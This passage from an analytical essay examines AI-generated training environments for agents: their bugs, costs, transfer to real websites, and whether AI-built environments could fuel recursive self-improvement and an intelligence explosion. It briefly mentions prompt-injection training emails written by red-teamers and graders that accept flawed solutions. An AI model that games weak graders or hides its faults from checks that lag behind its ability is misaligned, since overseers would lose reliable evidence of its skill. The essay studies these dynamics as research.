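A sensible task can also be set in software that doesn't work. People who checked Chae and colleagues' recreated websites rated their appearance 4.7 out of 5 and found that navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. If the search box is broken, an agent asked to find the cheapest apartment in a city may fail even if it acts correctly, or it may learn to avoid search boxes.

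Gaps in coverage are harder to see, because every task in the collection may be fine. Song and colleagues measured one with a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters. Some of their test tasks left out a detail that the agent had to ask the user for. Training with simulated customers raised the score on these from 22% to 30.5%, while training without them raised it only to 23.5%. Other test tasks lacked a tool that the agent needed. The training set had nothing like that, and scores stayed within about a point of the original 33.5%. (A smaller model did improve on the missing-tool tasks, from 20% to 24%, so the other practice sometimes carries over.)

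### Cheap copies and scarce experts

The lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy website clones still saw good reasons to use clones. Prices are a rough guide to the work that better ones require. Barber and Denain report that a typical website replica costs about $20,000 and a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000. Chae and colleagues' sites cost under $4 each.

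Bugs don't necessarily make an environment useless, though. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 applications that a pipeline generated from little more than 100 scenario names, for about 57 cents each. Two language models inspected a sample of 100. One found bugs in 74% of them but judged that the bugs blocked only 14% of the tasks. The other found bugs in 83% and judged that they blocked 11.5%. The same models judged that about half the tasks in Song and colleagues' applications were blocked. Training on either collection still raised small models' scores on some outside benchmarks.

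Some tasks depend on an expert's contribution as well as working software. In Peter McIntyre's prompt-injection environments, if the attacks hidden in the emails are weak, the model learns to resist weak attacks, even if the email program is flawless. Strong attacks require expert red-teamers, who he says are in short supply. A founder told Barber and Denain almost the opposite: finding experts "isn't that hard", and the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. Both could be right, because many accountants can describe a month-end close but very few people can invent an attack that the best models haven't encountered.

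The checking includes finding out whether the experts did the work themselves. A researcher at one of the newer developers worried that contractors were using language models to write the tasks. If so, a developer could be paying expert rates for AI-written work.

### Does adding more environments keep helping?

Several teams have trained copies of a model on different numbers of environments, then tested them mostly on benchmarks built by other groups. Dong and colleagues at ByteDance and Renmin University based their environments on descriptions of real tool servers and on web data. *SCALER* (2026) covers generated reasoning problems. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 visual environments from earlier projects, so their results concern the number and mix of environments rather than AI as the builder.

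| Study | Number of environments | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Up to 140 | Fastest rise over the first 20, slower afterwards |
| *Agent World Model* | 10, 100 and 526 | 10 lowered scores, 100 raised them, 526 raised them further |
| Dong and colleagues | 0 to 1,978 | Average on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, more slowly after 500 |
| *SCALER* | 8 to 2,739 | Small gains throughout |
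| Zhu and colleagues | Up to 200 | Best at 60, much worse at 160 |

In the four studies of generated environments, scores were still rising at the largest number of environments tested, though the rise had slowed in two of the studies. The averages can mislead, since half of the 20-point rise that Dong and colleagues report came from one test, web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

More environments can also mean more training. When Song and colleagues removed environments, they also removed the demonstrations recorded in them, so their curve combines the effects of variety and quantity. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept total computation fixed. The success rate in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

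Scores were lower overall in their main experiments, but training on 30 well-chosen environments worked better than training on all 200. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 13.8% of single-step tasks in unfamiliar environments before training, 17.6% after training on all 200, and 21.0% after training on the chosen 30. To choose them, the researchers had GPT-5 break recorded attempts into small skills, such as identifying the target's position. They then added environments that introduced new skills, and avoided near-duplicates and pairs that pushed the model's weights in opposite directions. Training on 30 environments picked evenly from human-defined categories gave a score of 17.9%, about the same as training on all 200.

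This problem may be smaller for agents that work with text. Zhu and colleagues converted the pictures in a set of environments to text. Training one model on all the text versions, instead of a separate model on each, lowered performance by 1.3%, compared with 10.7% for the visual versions. The researchers acknowledge that their budget may have been too small for the model to learn fully from so many environments. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that gains from adding environments run out quickly unless the environments are diverse, which is compatible with these results.

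The kind of task an agent practices seems to matter more than the subject. Collections of environments tend to advertise how many topics or tools they include, which can be a poor measure of diversity. Song and colleagues got almost the same result whether they used the half of their environments most like the test or the half least like it. *CrossEnv* (2026) similarly found that gains weren't consistently larger on tasks that more closely resembled the training tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about fictional worlds. Practice at comparisons improved their answers to real comparison questions, but adding extra constraints hurt performance because the agents started pasting the whole question into the search tool instead of breaking it down.

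### How far the skills carry

The best test of a copied website is whether training on it improves performance on live sites. Chae and colleagues tested their models on 220 tasks on real websites that they had excluded from training. The Qwen model's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and the Llama model's from 11.4% to 24.5%. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), training on imitations of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub also improved an agent's performance on the real sites.

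Some of what agents learn carries over to other kinds of software. According to *InfiniteWeb* (2026), practice on generated websites raised a model's score on desktop tasks from 24.5% to 31.4% and on phone tasks from 6.4% to 10.3%. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) reports improvement on all eight outside benchmarks it used, by an average of 10.6 points for a model with 35 billion parameters and 8.2 for one with 4 billion. The larger model's bigger gain is mild evidence that such training doesn't help only weak models.

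The gains tend to shrink as tasks get longer, which is a problem for automating jobs. In *Agent World Model*, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the function-calling tasks that needed the fewest steps, but by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. On a customer-service benchmark, the equivalent gains were 9.3 and 4.5 points. But in *CrossEnv*, models trained on workflows of up to 14 tool calls, and the two larger ones also improved on workflows of 24 to 28 calls. Those workflows are still short compared with a week of work. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to the work of an AI developer, with 555 generated environments for machine-learning research. Training on recorded attempts at these tasks raised overall scores on an outside benchmark for models of three sizes, but the gains varied a lot from task to task.

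Small differences between pipelines' results are not very reliable, because rival teams get different results for the same model. *Agent World Model* reports that Song and colleagues' training cut a Qwen model's overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 53.8 to 36.8. Dong and colleagues, using a later version of the leaderboard, found that the same training raised the score from 40.4 to 47.6.

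There is even less evidence on whether model-written tasks teach as well as human-written ones. The closest comparison is in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026). One copy of a Llama model trained on 25,000 problems from real programming contests, and another trained on 20,000 generated problems of four types. The second copy did better on mathematics, which neither had practised, and was more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten attempts. However, the two sets of problems were only roughly equal in size, and the paper doesn't establish that the two runs used equal computation. Contest problems are also very different from real work, so the result is weak evidence about the tasks that McIntyre's experts write.

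### Can a model build what it doesn't understand?

Transformer describes the main objection as a catch-22. Models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to create data that captures them, and won't understand them until they have that data. For example, a model may not know that insurance offices often settle disputed claims by phone. It would then build an insurance office with no phone, and the agent trained there would never learn to call. Dwarkesh Patel, who shares this objection, expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

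The results on live websites rule out the strongest form of this objection, because models learned something about real websites from copies that other models built. But models' training text includes a lot about websites. The objection is much stronger for work that people learn on the job and rarely write down.

One reply is that real software and records can supply what the model doesn't know. A real accounting program comes with its own rules and error messages, so the builder doesn't have to understand them. The measured benefit is modest so far. Replacing LegoEnv's public datasets with invented data lowered scores only slightly, and the applications in *Agent World Model* were useful with almost no real material. But both studies used familiar kinds of business software, where a model can guess most of the details.

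Dong and colleagues report the most suggestive result. They trained a 14-billion-parameter agent in environments built by GPT-OSS-120B, and it reached 65.4% on a customer-service benchmark where GPT-OSS-120B scores 55.0%. However, the agent first learned from 40,000 demonstrations by a different model, so the environments may not explain its higher score. Tasks built from real sources also have gaps. *WebAnything* (2026) builds its tasks from the real web and outperformed other training collections in its own comparison, but it has few long tasks with many stages.

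Another reply is that deployment shows developers what they missed. If users keep asking for something an agent can't do, the developer can build tasks for it. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use its users' data this way, but they give no before-and-after results. Dong and colleagues tested an automated version without users. An agent read the failures on freshly generated tasks, identified the weakest environments and wrote instructions for new tasks in them. On a set of database tasks, the first round raised the score from 29.5% to 36.3%, and the second to 38.1%. A system can therefore find and repair weaknesses by itself, but only those its own tasks expose. If the generated insurance office has no phone, no failure there will show that calls are missing. User records would reveal some of these omissions, but not in work that people don't yet give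 to agents.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to get around the problem by finding a far more efficient way to learn. A small sample of human-written tasks might then be enough to check that skills carry over to a new field. None of the experiments here can test that, because they all use existing training methods.

The remaining reply is to have experts specify the tasks and AI build them. Browser Use has shown that a little human judgement can cover many tasks, since one long day of labelling gave it a filter that mostly agreed with its staff. But those staff were judging whether a web task was suitable, which takes much less expertise than designing one. How much this approach would reduce the work of McIntyre's red-teamers depends on how much of that work is thinking of attacks. A model could write a hundred emails from an expert's one-paragraph description of a new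 attack, but someone would still have to think of the attack.

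## Does automation move the limit on training from labour to compute?

A developer pays to build a task and then pays for the computing power an agent uses while practising on it. Automation reduces the wages spent on building the task but adds computing costs, because agents have to write the task and then attempt it many times to find out whether it is any good.

### Why a cheap task can be expensive

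Mechanize has argued that developers should spend much more on building each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start with the length of an attempt. An agent produced about 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a typical SWE-bench Verified task, and about 100,000 on the harder tasks that developers were using for training by August 2025. Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens per attempt a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts at each task:

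500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

Developers reuse tasks in later experiments and models. With five uses, the computing power for one task comes to $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing power are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. If a developer buys a $100 task with a vague prompt and a weak grader, the model learns very little from most of the $2,400 of computing power spent on it. They therefore expect spending on each task to rise in proportion to the computing power it uses.

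Complements don't have to cost the same amount, though. Suppose the value of a training run is Dᵃ × Cᵇ, where D is spending on tasks and C is spending on computing power. The best way to divide a budget is then

D ÷ C = a ÷ b

Both kinds of spending rise in proportion, as Erdil and colleagues predict. But if a is a tenth of b, the right price for a task that uses $2,400 of computing power is $240. Their essay doesn't estimate a or b, so it makes a good case against $5 tasks but a weaker one for $2,400 tasks. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells expensive tasks.

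### What laboratories pay

In a forecast that readers can now check, Erdil and colleagues wrote that within about a year laboratories would favor quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. Laboratories would also move away from procedural generation, in which a program produces tasks in bulk, and from tasks written by large numbers of low-paid contractors.

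The price forecast looks somewhat high. Around the middle of that year, several people told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Some especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000, but such prices were rare. Contract terms may explain some of the range, since two founders independently said that a laboratory pays four to five times as much for exclusive use.

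Later, less direct evidence suggests that the highest prices have risen. Mechanize's job listing for an *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year for an entry-level position. At one task a week and 48 working weeks a year, the salary alone comes to $6,250 per task. To cover that, Mechanize would have to charge well above the usual range or sell each task to several laboratories. Halluminate, a nine-person startup that simulates financial work, has annualized revenue of more than $50 million, according to Inc. Russia in October 2026. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. If prices rose at the same rate, a $2,000 task would cost between $5,700 and $8,000 a year later.

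Whole applications cost far more than single tasks. A high-quality copy of Slack costs $300,000, and andersonbcdefg writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that laboratories sometimes pay millions for copies of products like Salesforce. But a laboratory can reuse an application for hundreds of tasks and for later models. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website clones. At the usual price of $20,000 each, 300 clones would cost only $6 million.

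Laboratories show little sign of having abandoned automatic generation. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train V3.2, and Kourabi and Patel expect other laboratories to have automated pipelines too. Greenblatt judged in August 2026 that AI labor had improved environments much more than extra experts had, which also counts against the forecast by Erdil and colleagues. But Kourabi and Patel found that people still wrote most rubrics. Erdil and colleagues were right that developers would pay for quality, but they seem to have underestimated how much of it would come from automation.

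### What a billion dollars buys

In a September 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considered a developer that spent 5% of its budget on environments, which for the largest companies could easily be $1 billion. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He estimated that $100 pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. Engineers would probably make similar environments in batches, so even at $100 each they could put a lot of work into each batch.

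He also thought spending on an environment could reasonably be within the same order of magnitude as the cost of training on it. But he put that training cost at only $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply $7.50 per attempt.

Much of the gap could be the difference between what computing power costs a developer and what customers pay for it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.29 billion in revenue. Serving therefore cost about 15 cents per dollar of sales. At that ratio, an attempt priced at $7.50 costs about $1.10 to run, and the lifetime bill of $2,400 falls to about $350. (The ratio is an average over all of Anthropic's products, so this is a rough conversion.)

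Whether $350 or $2,400 is the better figure depends on what else the developer could do with the chips. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, training costs only what it takes to run them. If customers would buy all the available computing power, training on the task means giving up $2,400 in sales. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its supply of computing power, which supports Erdil and colleagues' use of the retail price.

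The filing also gives a rough upper limit on what Anthropic can have spent on data. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, including salaries, sales and environments. For the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million and $8.95 billion spent on computing. Together with the revenue, those figures imply about $8 billion in other costs.

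Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing in those six months went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments over a year, it spent about $1 on them for every $12 of this computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. These totals include pretraining and experiments as well as reinforcement learning, so the gap must be smaller for reinforcement learning alone. It may also be changing quickly. Scale AI, a large data supplier, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

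### Mechanize's two proposals

The argument for hand-made tasks fits poorly with replication training, which the same three people proposed in June 2025. Barnett and colleagues then wanted enough tasks for thousands of years of practice. They expected reinforcement learning on that scale to add little to the total cost of training, because most of that cost is computing power. In August, they predicted that developers would turn away from "cheap automation" and employ full-time experts to craft individual tasks.

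The two proposals are easier to reconcile when the tasks are long. Filling 6,000 years of practice would take more than 600 million five-minute math problems, but only about 131,000 programs if each took a person 400 hours to rebuild. At $2,400 each, those programs would cost around $315 million, which a large developer could afford. Long tasks also justify spending more on each one. One MirrorCode run that rebuilt gotree cost $251, so 64 attempts would cost about $16,000, and it would be worth spending a few thousand dollars on better tests.

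They object that procedural generation makes tasks less varied and rewards less informative. Replication training could avoid both problems, since existing programs differ widely and the original program supplies the right answers.

The labor is harder to reconcile. Engineers couldn't convert that many programs one at a time, so replication training is practical only if they put most of their effort into a pipeline and leave the individual tasks to agents. That is automation, even if it isn't cheap, and it leaves much less work for the full-time experts that, according to the August essay, developers will rely on.

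### The price of a task that nobody writes

An automated pipeline makes many candidates and throws most of them away, so the tasks it keeps have to cover the cost of the rejects:

cost per accepted task = (generation + trial rollouts + human audit) ÷ share accepted

Consider a hypothetical pipeline that spends $20 on writing a candidate and then runs 64 trial attempts at $7.50 each to measure its difficulty. Nobody checks the results, and one candidate in four is good enough to keep:

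($20 + $480 + $0) ÷ 0.25 = $2,000

With no human labour, the task costs as much to build as the most expensive ordinary tasks in Barber and Denain's survey. Trial rollouts make up 96% of that cost. Training on the task five times costs another $2,400, so automation almost doubles the computing power each task needs.

Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of producing a task. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. The same reduction would cut the $15 price to $9 and the cost of an attempt to $4.50. An attempt at $4.50 is plausible for 2026, since Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per task on ProgramBench. The trial rollouts would then cost $288, and the accepted task would cost $1,232.

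The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the $2,000 example. It values an expert's time at $100 an hour.

| Change | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| Tokens cost $9 per million | $1,232 |
| Eight trial attempts instead of 64 | $320 |
| Cheap checks remove half the candidates before any trials | $1,040 |
| One candidate in ten is good enough, instead of one in four | $5,000 |
| An expert spends an hour on each accepted task | $2,100 |
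| An expert spends an hour on every candidate | $2,400 |
| An expert spends 40 hours on each accepted task | $6,000 |

An hour of expert time costs little compared with $2,000 of computing power, especially if the expert sees only the tasks that have passed every automatic check. But a week costs twice as much as everything else combined.

OpenSWE's cost of $163 per usable environment fits the same formula. Each environment that ran cost about $20 to build and $13 for four trial attempts, and OpenSWE kept a fifth of these environments. The low price depends on running so few trials, and a pipeline that needs tasks with a 2% pass rate has to pay for many more.

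The formula leaves out one cost and one benefit. The cost is for the machines that run the software the agent is using, which token prices don't include. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pesut and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of running that software and argues that small savings per rollout add up over a training run. The benefit is that a developer can train later models on the successful trial attempts, so the money spent on trials isn't entirely lost.

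### One bit per attempt

In his 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gets very little information from its computation compared with pretraining. A model in pretraining predicts the next token and immediately learns what it was. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely). An agent with a pass-or-fail grader might produce a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit. Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

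An attempt supplies a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the pass rate is p, the information in each result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Combining this formula with the $480 training run shows how much the difficulty of a task matters:

| Pass rate | Information from 64 attempts | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 bits | $7.50 |
| 25% | 52 bits | $9 |
| 2% | 9 bits | $53 |
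| 0% (an impossible task) | None | All $480 wasted |

Grading errors waste more. If 2% of attempts at a task succeed, a perfect grader's verdict provides 0.14 bits of information about whether an attempt succeeded. A grader that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 1% of failures provides about 0.10 bits, a loss of more than a quarter. This supports Mechanize's argument that weak graders waste computing power.

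Ord calls these figures upper limits on what a model could learn. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. Learning that an attempt at a difficult task succeeded is probably more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board. Builders want tasks with low pass rates partly for this reason, even though each bit takes more compute.

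Longer tasks make the problem worse. At a million tokens per attempt, a training run costs $960 per task instead of $480, and the result of each attempt still supplies at most one bit. Falling prices offset some of the added cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. But developers keep moving to harder tasks, and three successive 40% price cuts would roughly cancel a fivefold increase in transcript length.

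Ord's argument also suggests that computing power won't be the only limit. He suspects that because reinforcement learning supplies so little information, it makes models much better at the tasks they practice without improving them broadly. His example is DeepMind's game-playing agents. Training them on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. If language models had the same weakness, a developer would need environments for every field it cared about, however many chips it owned. But agents trained on copies of websites also improved on the live sites, which shows that language models carry over some skills and that the weakness is at least less severe for them.

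### When expert review is still the limit

At the example's prices, a developer that wanted a million new tasks a year would spend $2 billion building them automatically and $2.4 billion training with them. The total of $4.4 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic was spending on computing for training, research and internal use in early 2026, which was about $12 billion a year.

An hour of expert checking for each accepted task would add a million hours, about a tenth of what Mercor sells in a year at its recent rate. A week for each task would require 40 million hours, four times what Mercor sells in a year. A shortage of qualified people could limit the developer long before its budget did.

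Computing power becomes the limit when a program can check the result and people need to spend no more than about an hour on each task. The best candidates are bug fixes with known solutions, changes to a database and programs to rebuild. Even for these, a developer that is short of chips may prefer to buy tasks from people, because paying them leaves more computing power for training.

Expert review remains the limit when only an expert can recognize good work. The cost of review is then likely to grow with the number of attempts as well as the number of tasks, because a rubric that an expert approved may still fail on an unexpected answer. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of 64 legal memos, at $100 an hour, the review would cost about $1,070, more than double the $480 of computing power. Reviewing only a sample would be cheaper but would miss more of the grader's mistakes.

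Labour and compute both limit training on long professional tasks. Inc. Russia describes a Halluminate task in which an agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal keep changing. Each attempt uses a lot of tokens because there is so much to read, and anyone checking the revised contract has to know the same material. Laboratories and their suppliers already seem to face both shortages. Anthropic reports having less computing power than it could use, and the founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that the only limit on its revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks without lowering their quality.

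## Would AI-built environments make AI progress accelerate?

A model that builds good training environments helps train its successor. If the successor is better at building environments, it can help train a still better model, and so on. This loop speeds up progress significantly only if better models build much better environments and those environments make the next model much better.

### What 20% of the work is worth

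Suppose a company needs 100 researcher-months to develop each new model and spends 20 of them on environments. AI then takes over that part and does it for free. The same team can finish the remaining 80 researcher-months in 80% of the time:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Progress becomes 1.25 times as fast and stays at that speed, because environments that are already free can't get any cheaper.

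The 20% figure is only an example. Guesses reported by Transformer put data generation at around 20% of AI companies' computing power, but automation saves labor rather than computing power. An automated pipeline needs extra computing power for its trial rollouts, so a company that is short of chips would speed up by less than a factor of 1.25.

The company could gain more by making more environments, or better ones. It might shift its research toward methods that use far more of them, for example by covering 500 professions instead of 50. The environments might get better as well as cheaper, so that the same amount of training produces a more capable model. Both effects could keep growing as models improve.

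### From a gain to an acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such gains build on each other, based on how much an improvement in one generation of models adds to the next. The table starts with a model that gains 10 extra points on some scale of capability. It shows how many extra points each later generation gains, depending on how much of the improvement carries over from one generation to the next.

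| Passed on per point | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 74 |

At 0.5, the gains shrink with each generation, and the loop roughly doubles the original gain in total. Above 1, each generation gains more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

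They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. For example, suppose a 1% more capable model builds environments that are 0.8% better, and 1% better environments make the next model 0.3% more capable:

strength of the environment loop = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

This loop would die out on its own. But AI also speeds up research in other ways, such as by writing more efficient training code, and the strengths of separate loops add up. If the other loops totaled 0.8, the environment loop would raise the total to 1.04, which is enough to make progress accelerate. AI-built environments could therefore trigger acceleration without being its main cause.

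An acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of the process until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. Suppose half the cost of training a model goes on practice that a program can grade, and half on practice that needs expert judgment. If AI makes the first kind ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45%, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement would raise that only to 1.98, and improving the first kind alone could never take it past 2. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. In environment building, GitHub bug fixes with a test and a clear report are low-hanging apples, and their supply is limited.

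### Better environments are already in the trend

In a September 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt replied to people who expected AI to leap ahead once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. He suspected that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. If so, the measured trend already includes their effect, and companies have to keep improving their environments to keep up that pace.

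He thinks trends in AI usually work this way. A steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, many of which look to the people involved as if they should break it. He counts perhaps two advances in the last 20 years or so that did break the trend: deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, the pretraining of text generators such as GPT-1.

One objection is that companies had only recently started to take the quality of environments seriously, so the trend couldn't yet include the effect. Greenblatt replies that the extra people and money would come from other projects that were nearly as useful, so the net gain would be small. He also expects methods of generating data to go out of date sooner than other algorithmic advances. That would weaken the loop, because each generation of AI systems could reuse less from the one before.

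He conceded that AI systems generating their own training environments could make progress superexponential, meaning the growth rate would rise. But he didn't expect this to affect overall progress much, and he thought any effect would build up gradually.

Greenblatt's argument works well against the idea that one improvement will cause a jump, but it is weaker against a feedback loop. He explains the steady trend partly by exponential growth in the effort that companies put into research. If AI labor made total effort grow faster than that, progress would accelerate even if each advance were of a familiar kind.

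### Practice above the human level

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that a shortage of data won't stop the loop. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the supply of chips stays roughly constant, and distinguishes three kinds of shortage.

| Shortage | Example | Expected effect during an explosion |
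|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Too few coding environments of the current difficulty | Little or none |
| Quality | No environments hard enough to improve a skill further | Slower progress above the level of top human experts |
| Coverage | No environments at all for some skill | Slower progress when AI invents new techniques |

Forethought dismisses quantity because software progress, by definition, means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and data. A company can also reuse the same data in many experiments. Agents stop learning from tasks they have mastered, but Forethought would count the harder tasks they need next as a matter of quality.

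Quality is a bigger problem because most current methods rely on something people have already made. In replication training, for example, the original program supplies the right answers. An AI system that writes better software than anyone else can't improve by copying existing programs. It would need environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists, and AI would have to create those environments from scratch.

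Forethought thinks AI systems could build environments that train them past the level of human experts, because writing a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already write tasks that they couldn't solve themselves. But building these environments would take more thought and computing power than extracting knowledge from experts, so progress would slow when AI reached expert level. The slowdown could be small, because data quality in many fields has already been getting close to the level of top experts, and software progress may not have slowed in those fields.

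AI's own inventions create the coverage problem. Forethought defines the explosion as starting when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. It expects those systems will still need far more practice than people do. Current language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned about the transformer, the design they are built on, from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it.

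If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, people will have written nothing about it for models to learn from. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough for models that need so many examples, and environments built around the old methods would be less useful too. AI systems could then be worse than people at using techniques that AI had invented. Forethought calls the extra work of catching up a "paradigm tax". A company could catch up by generating a large and varied set of examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer of them. The tax would disappear once models could learn a new technique about as efficiently as people do.

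Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. This conclusion applies only after AI has matched human researchers. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay AI in reaching that point, because companies might need to build environments for most parts of AI research.

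### Does every step get harder by the same amount?

Forethought gives an example in which AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. Progress is slower, but the second step is still much faster than the first.

The conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same for both steps. The table shows what happens if it grows.

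| Handicap on the first step | Handicap on the second step | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 6 months | 6 months |

In this example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the steps to eliminate the acceleration. This large margin depends on the assumption that the second step would otherwise take a quarter as long as the first. If the steps would otherwise take four months and three months, an increase in the handicap from 1.5 to 2 would eliminate the acceleration.

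In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a constant handicap slows everything down but leaves the elasticities unchanged, so a loop with a strength above 1 stays above 1. A handicap that grows with capability lowers the elasticities and can bring the loop's strength below 1.

The handicap may grow. A model judge with no reference answer can miss far more of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's. If checking keeps falling behind model ability, each generation's environments will contain more undetected faults. Harder tasks also tend to need longer rollouts, which use more compute, and in a software explosion the number of chips barely grows. But stronger models should write better graders, and the paradigm tax would shrink as learning became more efficient.

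Forethought also considers a version with the opposite effect. Data quality may get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the level of top experts, then stop getting harder once AI passes the human level. The historical trend would already include that growing difficulty, so progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests. Forethought prefers its main version because it sees a real difference between extracting knowledge and creating it. But it has no measurements that favor either version, so the equal handicap is a plausible guess.

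A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that an explosion might be impossible until AI can learn from roughly as few examples as people do, because good research taste has to keep up with a changing field. If so, the paradigm tax would prevent the explosion from starting, not just slow its early stages.

The title of Forethought's analysis also covers only data. Some algorithmic advances improve results only when a company trains larger models, and Forethought says this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. It classifies this obstacle as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

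### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks the missing data will cause much longer delays. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

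Reed observes that models get good at what they practice. He sees Mechanize's week of work on each task as a sign that AI gains skills piecemeal. Practice requires a record of the work itself, and for most jobs the available text only describes the work. Programming is the main exception, because the code is both the record and the product. He compares current training for most other work to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. He says Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

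Reed thinks more efficient learning doesn't solve this, because even a hundredfold improvement doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doubts that simulation can solve it, because an AI system can't tell whether it is getting better at a job it doesn't understand. He points out that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulators also can't contain information that doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product. Reed concludes that an isolated system that trained against its own tests would only appear to be approaching superintelligence, and that AI companies will have to put their systems to work throughout the economy to find out what those systems are bad at.

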